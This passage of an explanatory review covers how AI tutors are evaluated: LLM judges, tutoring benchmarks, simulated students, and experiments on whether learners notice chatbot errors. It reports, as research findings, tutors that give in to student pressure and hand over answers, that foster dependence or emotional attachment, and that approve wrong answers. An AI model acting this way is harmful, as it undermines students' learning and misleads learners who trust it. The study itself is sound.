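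The researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4, a large closed model from Anthropic. Its overall scores came within seven points of the human ones for three of the four models they checked, but differed more for DeepSeek-R1 8B. Claude also miscounted sentences, so they used a script to measure the length of replies. A person then reviewed all of Claude's judgments, but saw its scores and reasons first, which may have influenced the final marks.

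Training can make a judge better. More than 50 teams entered the BEA competition, where the aim was to predict the human labels for 1,547 replies. The replies came from seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3, and from human tutors. The main measure, macro F1, needs some explanation. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the evaluator's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of replies deserving the label that the evaluator finds. The two combine as

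F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. An evaluator that labeled every reply "yes", meaning that the reply identified the mistake, would be right 73.6% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.85 for "yes" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro F1 would be only 0.28. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

| What the evaluator had to judge | Always the commonest label | Best entry | Best entry, with "yes" and "to some extent" merged |
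|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | 28.3 | 71.8 | 91.9 |
| Locates the mistake | 24.5 | 59.8 | 84.0 |
| Offers guidance | 23.1 | 58.3 | 78.6 |
| Makes the next step clear | 22.0 | 70.9 | 86.6 |

The best evaluators could usually tell when a reply had missed a mistake completely, but they had trouble with partial successes. People also had some trouble with these. The annotators' agreement was about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so no evaluator could be expected to score 100.

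An evaluator's average can also hide a high error rate on one tutor. Across all the entries, labels for Llama 3.1 8B's replies differed from the human labels 42% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4 and 18% for Phi-3. Kochmar and colleagues describe Phi-3's replies as generally incoherent, which probably made them easy to label.

In a separate track, the best entry scored a macro F1 of 97.0 at identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply. The tutors evidently have recognisable styles, so an evaluator trained on their replies might partly learn to recognise the author, and do worse on a tutor missing from its training data.

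Researchers have since built evaluators that a school could run itself. *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 ways of setting up five open-weight models. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on noticing the mistake from 62.2 to 71.7, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B reached 75.0. Gemma 3 27B, trained with extra artificial examples, scored highest at 77. These scores are not directly comparable with the winning 71.8 because they come from the competition's development data instead of its test data.

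When Bhalerao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on, its score fell to 22 because it solved the maths problems instead of labelling the tutor's replies. A school that builds its own evaluator should read some of the output as well as the score.

Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on human-labelled replies from the competition and on 12,150 more that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled. The additional data raised the evaluator's score for judging whether a tutor had noticed the mistake from 62.4 to 69.5 with three labels, and from 84.0 to 96.1 with two. But the evaluator also mislabelled more of the "to some extent" replies as "yes", 65.1% compared with 50% before. Al Hannan and colleagues don't describe how they chose the test replies, so it is hard to know whether a school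 would get similar results.

A trained evaluator of this size seems much safer than an untrained small judge like Phi-4. A school could use one to find replies that miss a mistake entirely, and have a teacher read a sample of the rest. The school would still need another way to find false statements, because neither of these evaluators was trained to detect them.

### When the conversation gets longer

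CSTutorBench and the BEA competition both judge one reply at a time. *SafeTutors*, by Hazra and colleagues, includes both single questions and conversations in which the student writes five to eight messages. The rise in pedagogical failures from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations covers only one of the benchmark's 11 categories, pedagogical relationship risk. A reply falls into this category if it encourages the student to treat the tutor as an unquestionable authority, depend on it for decisions, or become emotionally attached to it.

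A tutor can teach badly without saying anything false. In one scripted conversation, two white socks cost 45 cents, which is 25 cents more than one brown sock, and the student has to find the price of 15 brown socks. The student first says the relationship between the prices is confusing, later demands the answer and finally asks the tutor to solve the whole problem. One brown sock costs 20 cents, so the answer is $3. A tutor that gives in and supplies this correct answer has done the student's work.

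Factual errors belong to a separate category, which covers made-up claims, misleading explanations and distorted or one-sided accounts. The rate of this kind of harm moved in the opposite direction, falling from 60.5% of single replies to 11.9% of conversations. In physics, the rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 92.9% to 31.3%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models give better-grounded answers.

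Differences in wording may also explain the gap between the single questions and the conversations. Both start from similar problems, but the researchers generated them separately, using different methods to provoke each kind of failure. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of wording, including for the rise in pedagogical harm. The researchers also kept only the questions that GPT-5.2 judged likely to draw out bad teaching, so the 60.5% doesn't mean that these models give false answers to most ordinary physics or chemistry questions.

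The student's messages in these conversations are also written in advance, so the student stays confused no matter how good the explanation is. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tutor gives in under pressure, but it can't show whether a student would have understood the first hint.

### Simulated students and real ones

Researchers often use a language model to play a student who reacts to the tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained TutorRL with such a student, and many tests use one too. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these students are by having models predict what the student would write next in about 1,900 real chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi's maths platform.

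When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 playing that student made the same error only 2.2% of the time. Its prompt was almost the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used with a smaller model as the student. Other prompting methods reproduced the error in 0.9% to 3.2% of cases, and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on real chats did so in 5% to 8%. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, GPT-4.1 reproduced the error in only 18.7% of cases.

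This is a demanding standard, because a student can get a question wrong in many ways, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could predict every error. But the simulated students that relied on prompts also differed from real students in more basic ways, giving correct answers too often and writing too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven even with a real conversation as an example. When a tutor suggested entering the answer, the real student replied "yes", while one model replied "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

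These differences probably make a tutor's job too easy. A real student working on the circle of radius 3 might write only "18.8?", and the tutor would have to find out which mistake produced it. A simulated student is more likely to write out the calculation, which reveals the mistake.

Real students may also ignore the tutor's guidance. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, used GPT-5-mini to rate 9,490 chats on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the student follows the tutor's direction). Two people who checked a sample agreed with about 79% of the ratings.

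| Type of conversation | Collections | Average rating in each |
|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks for tutoring | 4 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Chatbots instructed to guide students | 3 | 0.30, 0.36 and 0.68 |
| Chatbots without such instructions | 2 | −0.07 and −0.02 |

Simulation alone does not explain the gap, because one of the four benchmark collections consists of real students chatting with human tutors, and it averaged 0.76. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students find it easier to dismiss a chatbot because they are not being rude to a person. Age may also matter, since the two guiding chatbots with low ratings served university students, while the one rated 0.68 served school students on Khan Academy. The Khan Academy conversations were also selected as good examples.

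Students who ignore a hint may be learning just as much as those who follow it. They may know what they need, or may have been stuck for hours. But testing a tutor only on cooperative students doesn't show what it does when a student doesn't answer its question. One likely response is to ask the same question again.

### Errors and repetition in real use

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary conversations. It covers 900 conversations between 35 chatbots and their intended users, mostly college students. Teachers wrote instructions for each chatbot, and most attached course files. Thirty chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models, so the results describe large closed models and may well understate the error rates of small ones.

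GPT-5.6-Sol checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure. The most common was skipping a step the teacher's instructions required, in 53.8% of conversations. False, made-up or miscalculated content, including wrongly marked answers, appeared in 10.1%.

Three of the other kinds are especially relevant to a tutor:

- A missed error, such as accepting 7 × 8 = 54, occurred in at most 10% of conversations.
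- A false error, such as rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer, also occurred in at most 10%.
- Repetition across turns, counted only when the conversation made no progress, occurred in between 4% and 10%. Liu and colleagues report that at least 34 conversations had this problem.

A related label applies when a tutor ignores a student's confusion, for example by repeating an explanation word for word after the student says "I still don't get it." This also occurred in at most 10% of conversations.

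The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed closely with two of the researchers on 45 conversations, with an agreement score of 0.85 on the same kind of scale as before. But a failure that occurs in 5% of conversations would come up only about twice in 45, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises the rarer failures, including repetition.

Of the four main tests here, EduWild is the only one that scores repetition at all:

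| Test | What it judges | Factual errors | Repetition across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and Kageler | One reply | One of 8 criteria | Not scored |
| Kochmar and colleagues | One reply | Not scored separately | Not scored |
| Hazra and colleagues | One reply or a scripted conversation | One of 11 categories | Not scored |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole real conversation | Several of 29 labels | Scored |

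CSTutorBench could not measure whether a tutor repeats its earlier replies, because its prompts include the student's earlier attempts but no earlier tutor replies. The BEA dialogues do include them, but the rubric does not score whether a reply says something new. Counting loops by the criterion that Pipis and colleagues used would also miss an explanation that a tutor gives in two separate replies, because that criterion applies within a single response.

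Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by adding instructions to ten of the chatbots, such as to keep claims within the evidence, ask for one thing at a time and not repeat completed work. They had 200 college students play the intended user, half with the original version and half with the revised one. Repetition across turns fell from 17.8% of conversations to 2.8%, and incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1%, but giving away answers too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

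Repetition was more common with the original chatbots in this trial than in real use, perhaps because participants had to keep chatting for at least three minutes. Accuracy also improved much more than it did with Lane and Kageler's longer prompt. Large models may be better at following an instruction to check their claims. Many of these conversations were also about a syllabus or a writing task, where admitting that the information is missing is often enough. Nobody has tried the same instructions on a small model.

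A school could run a rough version of the repetition test itself. A teacher would ask the tutor to explain something, answer "I still don't get it" two or three times, and note whether each new reply changes the approach and is still correct. Doing this for 20 or 30 syllabus topics would take an afternoon and would test for repetition and hallucination together, which most published tests do not.

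## Whether learners notice a tutor's errors, and what unnoticed errors cost

Some errors will reach students however carefully a school tests its tutor, and the harm they do depends partly on whether students notice them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using a chatbot with errors planted in its answers. Most learners had trouble spotting the errors, even with access to reading material and the internet, and the errors they missed harmed their learning.

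### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The 177 participants were college students and adult learners studying introductory statistics on a website much like an online course. They worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any point. The researchers had programmed it to make a specific factual error about the participant's current topic. Participants could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

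Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, reports that learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed, perhaps because learners who trust a wrong explanation and then fail the problem blame themselves.

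Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the share who noticed may be higher than 15%. In an earlier experiment on automatic marking by Li, Hsu and colleagues (*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*), 17 of 36 students said they had noticed marking errors that they didn't report.

The practice scores suggest a rough upper limit of 44% on the share of learners who noticed an error. This is 27.5/63, the share that would produce the average score of 27.5% if learners who noticed did as well as the group without errors (about 63%) and everyone else got every problem wrong. Learners who missed an error surely got some problems right, so the true share was probably lower. The limit would be higher if some learners saw that a reply was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer.

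The drop of 30 points or more is probably larger than most students would see with an ordinary tutor, because the researchers placed each error in the topic the learner was practising. Some of an ordinary tutor's errors, such as a wrong name, don't affect the answer. The score also combines brief and lasting harm. A learner who copies a wrong answer loses the mark even if they forget the answer a minute later, while one who comes to believe a wrong rule may keep it for years.

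The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers relied on statistical modelling to separate the effect of the errors from other differences between learners. They also wrote the errors themselves, so the results are about how people respond to fluent false statements from any model, not just small ones. *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, is about adult learners, and children might do better or worse.

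Women and learners who knew less about statistics at the start had larger drops in their practice scores when they met errors. Learners with less experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors. Offline tutors are partly meant for these learners, for example in rural Uganda, where few people use the internet, so they may reach the people least likely to catch a small model's mistakes.

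### Why learners don't check

Most learners missed the errors even though a textbook was one click away. According to Stevens News, one reason is that many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a child who has never learned the area of a circle won't notice a conflict if the tutor gives it as 2πr. Neither will a child who already confuses area with circumference, because the wrong answer matches what they believe.

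Catching an error takes three steps. The learner has to suspect the reply, decide to check it, and find and understand the right answer. With made-up chances of 30%, 70% and 70%, the chance of completing all three is

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147

or about 15%. A better textbook helps only with the last step. Even if every check succeeded, the learner would catch just 21% of errors, because the missing suspicion is the main obstacle.

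The way chatbots write makes learners less likely to suspect errors. Li says that chatbots seem competent because they are eloquent and confident, and that some participants who were new to statistics assumed the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported errors more often. A model can write just as smoothly when it is guessing, so the style of a reply is poor evidence that it is true.

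Younger students also have trouble judging replies. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems to explore with ChatGPT 3.5. The students rated each reply as not useful, as general or incomplete, or as useful. The researchers separately sorted the replies into strong ones, which explained a mechanism or required some thought, and weak ones, which were vague or circular or gave only isolated facts.

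Students gave one of the top two ratings to 75.9% of the strong replies and 71.4% of the weak ones. The middle rating meant "general or incomplete", so a student who gave it to a weak reply had arguably judged it well. But the students rated strong replies in nearly the same way, so they were hardly telling the two apart. The researchers measured this with a sensitivity score:

*d*′ = *z*(share of strong replies accepted) − *z*(share of weak replies accepted)

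Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A student who accepted 90% of strong replies and 20% of weak ones would score 2.1. The actual average was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Only 14 of the 63 students asked a follow-up question. Students who had a more positive attitude to AI, or who felt more confident about the topic beforehand, were worse at judging replies. The study looked at vague replies rather than false ones, which might be easier or harder to spot. But it does suggest that many teenagers won't question a reply that sounds like an explanation.

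Many students also have little reason to check the tutor's answers, because they want an answer more than an explanation. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyses 500 conversations from four courses and finds that students mainly use AI tutors to extract answers. When the tutor is optional, they use it mostly around deadlines, when they don't have time to read a textbook as well.

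A teacher is rarely there to correct a tutor's errors. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4 that was available to about 2,000 university students and was used heavily in the evening and at night. Most of the sampled replies were correct and helpful, but a student who gets a wrong one late at night has to find the error alone.

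### When the feedback approves a wrong answer

Students find a false statement especially hard to notice when it tells them that their wrong answer is right. The marking experiment by Li, Hsu and colleagues measured this, and it is the closest evidence here on the harm such statements do. In 2021, students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what each one did. A program then marked each explanation right or wrong.

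The program used a simple statistical method based on the words in the answer, not a language model, and was about 87% accurate, roughly the same as the course's teaching assistants. To create more errors, the researchers had it always mark two practice questions right and two wrong, regardless of what the student wrote. After every question, students also saw model answers and a diagram of the code. They later answered a slightly changed version of each question, for example with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than".

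The researchers ran the experiment with 36 students in an online survey and 29 others in interviews. In the survey, students could press a button if they thought the program had made a mistake. In the interviews, the researchers asked students directly whether their answer was right.

| Student's answer | Program's mark | Survey: judged own answer correctly | Survey: later question right | Interviews: judged own answer correctly | Interviews: later question right |
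|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 77% | 32% | 68% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right | 4% | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| Right | Right | 100% | 77% | 98% | 78% |
| Right | Wrong | 53% | 32% | 78% | 73% |

In the survey, students flagged only two of the 52 wrong answers that the program had approved, even though a correct answer was on the screen beside their own. Some of them may have noticed more and said nothing. Still, after a wrong answer was approved, students answered the later question correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 32% when the program had marked their answer wrong. These are raw percentages, but wrongly approving an answer also harmed learning in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and questions.

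One reason students missed the program's errors is that many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw they had been marked right. In the survey, they spent a median of about 7 seconds on it. They also seemed reluctant to admit a mistake after the program had approved it. Students who expected higher grades were less likely to notice the errors and lost more on the later questions, possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers.

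That last finding is compatible with the chatbot study, where learners who knew less lost more, if knowledge protects a student only where it is correct. A strong student is likely to notice a tutor's mistake in a formula they have already learned. But if the same student has a misconception and the tutor approves it, their own good record gives them strong reason to believe the tutor.

The results for right answers marked wrong are more encouraging. These marking errors hurt later performance in the survey, which had only 19 such cases, but did not reliably do so in the interviews. Some students lost marks because they reworded a correct answer and made it too vague. Li and colleagues suggest that explaining their thinking to an interviewer protected the others. A tutor could prompt the same kind of explanation by having students compare their answer with a model answer before moving on,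 whatever the mark.

### Visible and silent errors

Some errors are easier to notice than others. Herklotz and colleagues checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for their statistics mock exam and found at least one error in 167 (7%), although GPT-4 had the correct solutions. They grouped the errors by their likely effect on students.

Visible errors are mostly technical, and a student should notice them quickly. In ten cases, GPT-4 told a student who had correctly written 0.3021 euros that the answer was wrong and should have been 30 cents. In a question about owning dogs and cats, it added birds and fish. Errors like these waste time and cause frustration. Herklotz and colleagues warn that they may also lead an unsure student to doubt a correct answer.

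Silent errors are well-written but wrong explanations. In eight cases, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories do not (such as eye colour). The distinction affects which calculations make sense. A first-term student would have no reason to suspect the explanations were wrong.

The researchers divided the errors using their own judgement and did not test which ones students noticed. How noticeable an error is also depends on the reader. For example, using 2πr for the area of a circle is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the subject.

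In the published counts, GPT-4 made errors in 11% of its replies to wrong or incomplete answers (137 of about 1,238), but in only 2.6% of its replies to correct ones (30 of about 1,151). Students who had made a mistake were therefore about four times as likely to receive faulty feedback, and they were the least able to recognise it. Petukhova and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, most of their tutors also made more errors when the student was wrong.

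### How unnoticed errors add up

A single missed error may matter little, but a student might read 20 replies in one evening. Suppose that each reply has the same chance of containing an error, that errors occur independently, and that the student notices 15% of them. If the error rate is *e*, the chance that the student misses at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.85*e*)²⁰

and the chance that the student notices no errors at all is

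(1 − 0.15*e*)²⁰

The table compares error rates of 5% and 30%.

| In 20 replies | 5% error rate | 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 6 |
| Average number noticed | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Average number missed | 0.85 | 5.1 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 58% | 99.7% |
| Chance of noticing none | 86% | 40% |

With the tutor that gets 30% of replies wrong, two in five students would notice no errors in an evening of 20 replies, which would contain six on average. An evening with no noticed errors is only about twice as likely with the tutor that gets 5% wrong, so a student can learn very little about a tutor's accuracy from one.

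By the same calculation, a school gains little by relying on students to be more careful. Doubling the share of errors they notice, from 15% to 30%, would reduce the number missed with the less accurate tutor from 5.1 to 4.2. Lowering that tutor's error rate from 30% to 25% would have almost the same effect. Its students would have to notice 86% of its errors to miss as few as students of the tutor with a 5% error rate.

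These error rates are assumptions, but they have some basis in evidence. In the study by Petukhova and colleagues, 30% of replies from the best 8B model failed a strict check of factual accuracy, as did 4% of GPT-5's. Some of these failures would not mislead anyone. Errors also tend to cluster, since a tutor that starts with the wrong formula may use it for the rest of the conversation, so some students would see no errors while others would get a whole lesson based on one. The 15% figure comes from adults who earned a bonus for reporting errors, an incentive a child at home would not have.

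A teacher who reads all of the model's drafts, as in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, can catch many of these errors, but few offline learners will have such a teacher.

### When errors do little harm

Students who know the material can sometimes ignore a wrong answer. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave master's students in two courses multiple-choice tests on topics they had already covered. Some students saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, including wrong ones, on their first attempt, others saw them on their second, and the rest never saw them.

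The data analysis test had a maximum of 20 points, and GPT-4o scored 18. The 11 students who first worked alone averaged 16.2, then 17.1 after seeing its answers. The computer vision test had a maximum of 32 points, and GPT-4o scored 27, lower than most students. The nine students who first worked alone averaged 30.3, then 30.0 after seeing its answers. Two of them scored lower and none scored higher, but as a group they mostly kept their own answers.

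Another nine students, who saw GPT-4o's answers to the computer vision test from the start, averaged 27.6 on their first attempt, compared with 29.3 for the 16 students who never saw its answers. Students may find a wrong answer harder to resist before they have chosen their own. But the groups were small, and the main statistical tests found no conclusive effect of GPT-4o's answers in either course.

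Students using a small model would have faced more wrong answers. GPT-4o got 61% of the 70 data analysis questions completely right, averaged over twelve prompts, compared with 26% for Mistral 7B and 38% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The students didn't see the small models' answers, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to them.

An error may also do less harm when nobody expects the program to be an authority. In *Impact of Experiencing Misrecognition by Teachable Agents on Learning and Rapport*, Asano, Litman and colleagues (2023) studied programs that play a pupil while the learner teaches. The programs sometimes misheard the learner and responded oddly, but these errors were unrelated to how much the learners learned. However, mishearing someone differs from teaching a false fact, and the experiment predates most language-model tutors.

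Teachers can also use errors on purpose. Columbia University's *Categorizing student-AI interactions with custom chatbots in material and energy balances* describes a "novice" chatbot for a chemical engineering course, designed to make mistakes like a student's. The project has collected nearly 1,000 interactions and aims to help teachers get students to evaluate AI output critically. The paper doesn't report whether students learned more.

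Herklotz and colleagues plausibly suggest that noticing an error and spending more time on the question could strengthen a student's learning. A school could give students five worked solutions from its small tutor, tell them that two contain a mistake, and ask them to find the mistakes. The warning would remove the main obstacle to noticing errors in the statistics experiment, because every student would have a reason to be suspicious. A benefit from this exercise wouldn't show that unannounced errors help students learn.

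### Warning students

The simplest remedy is to tell students that the tutor can be wrong. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, did this with 23 German children aged 9 to 13, who used a voice tutor while programming in Scratch, a language in which programs are built from coloured blocks. The tutor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large closed model, and could see the child's screen. The children first watched a video explaining that the tutor's answers could be incorrect, and their teacher encouraged them to question answers they were unsure about.

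The children had good reason to question the tutor. Of its 1,170 replies about the task, 17% contained a central factual error, and another 19% were imprecise or misleading. When a child's program had a mistake relevant to the conversation, the tutor missed it in 61.5% of replies. Yet its replies almost always sounded natural, and about half were encouraging.

After the lesson, nine of the 23 children said they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct. Only 54 of their 1,216 spoken messages to the tutor about the task, or 4.4%, corrected it, and some of those corrections were about its tone or speed. The tutor gave 199 replies that contained a central error, and the children would have challenged only 27% of these even if each correction had addressed a different one. They usually just responded to what the tutor had said, most often with "yes".

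There was no group without a warning for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough for every child. Scratch also lets children check the tutor's help in a way that mathematics often doesn't, because they can run the program and see the cat go the wrong way. One child complained to someone else in the room that the tutor kept saying "that is great" when told that the program didn't work. The child could see that the reply was useless, much as a student can see that an explanation has been repeated. But neither Jacobs and colleagues nor the statistics and marking experiments measured whether repetition affected learning.

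A more specific warning might work better. Stringham et al. (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether people can learn the patterns in a model's failures. Teaching helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not improve the accuracy of the person and model working together. The approach also requires finding the patterns first, and Stringham et al. conclude that automatic methods for this need to improve.

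If a school has found in its own tests that its tutor often miscopies numbers, as the 8B model in the study by Petukhova and colleagues did, the school could warn students to check the numbers in each reply against those in the problem. Even a complete beginner can do that, whereas a warning that "this tutor may make mistakes" doesn't show them where to look.

### Shorter replies and expressions of doubt

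Developers can also change how the tutor writes. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two such changes in another quasi-experiment with learners of a technical subject. One version of the chatbot gave shorter replies, and another expressed uncertainty in every reply.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. They probably helped with fallacies because a reader who doesn't know the subject can sometimes still see that a conclusion doesn't follow from the step before it, and the gap is easier to spot in a short reply. But a false fact such as "the area of a circle is 2πr" looks just as convincing in a short reply as in a long one.

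Brevity also gives a small model fewer chances to be wrong, but a tutor can become too vague to help, as SocraticLM often did.

Constant expressions of uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to make these expressions more credible and keep learners engaged with the subject when they stop using the chatbot. A student who distrusts the tutor may well learn more by opening the textbook, but not by giving up.

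A simple calculation shows why constant doubt is a weak signal. Suppose that 30 of a tutor's 100 replies are wrong. If it sounds unsure in all of them, the student knows that some are wrong but not which ones to check. Now suppose that it sounds unsure in 80% of the wrong replies and 20% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds unsure | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Sounds sure | 6 | 56 | 10% |

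The student would have 38 replies to check instead of 100 and could catch at most 24 of the 30 errors. The other six would be more dangerous than before, because the student would have learned to trust replies that sound confident.

A tutor could do this only if it had some sign that an answer was likely to be wrong, such as the commit-abstain margin or disagreement among several answers to the same question. A school should check that the tutor is wrong more often when it signals doubt before telling students to rely on those signals.

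### Waiting until students know the basics

In Stevens News, Li makes the more cautious suggestion that students perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot when they first meet a concept, but could use one later, for example to prepare for a test. By then they would have some knowledge that a false statement might contradict.

The results on prior knowledge support this. Errors did more harm to learners who knew less about statistics, and the master's students who already knew computer vision mostly ignored GPT-4o's wrong answers. But neither experiment compared students who got a chatbot early with students who got it late. In the marking experiment, stronger students were also worse at noticing when the program had approved a wrong answer, so delay may protect students less well from this kind of error than from a tutor's false explanations.

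Waiting also has a drawback, because beginners are often the ones who want help. Liu and colleagues found that students used their course assistant more in introductory courses than in advanced ones. For a child with no teacher or tutor nearby, the alternative to a flawed explanation may be no explanation. The control group in the statistics experiment used a chatbot without errors, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot with errors is worse than no chatbot.

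A school could give students access to the tutor in stages. For a first lesson on circles, the tutor could show an explanation that a teacher has checked and use fixed rules to mark the answers, much as Arapai does with its algebra exercises. Each student could start asking the model open questions after solving a few problems without help, including one that tests whether they can tell area from circumference, instead of in a set week of term. In the dissertation, Li advises carrying out an impact assessment before deploying imperfect AI content. A school could do this by giving some classes early access and others late access, then comparing their results on a test taken without the tutor.
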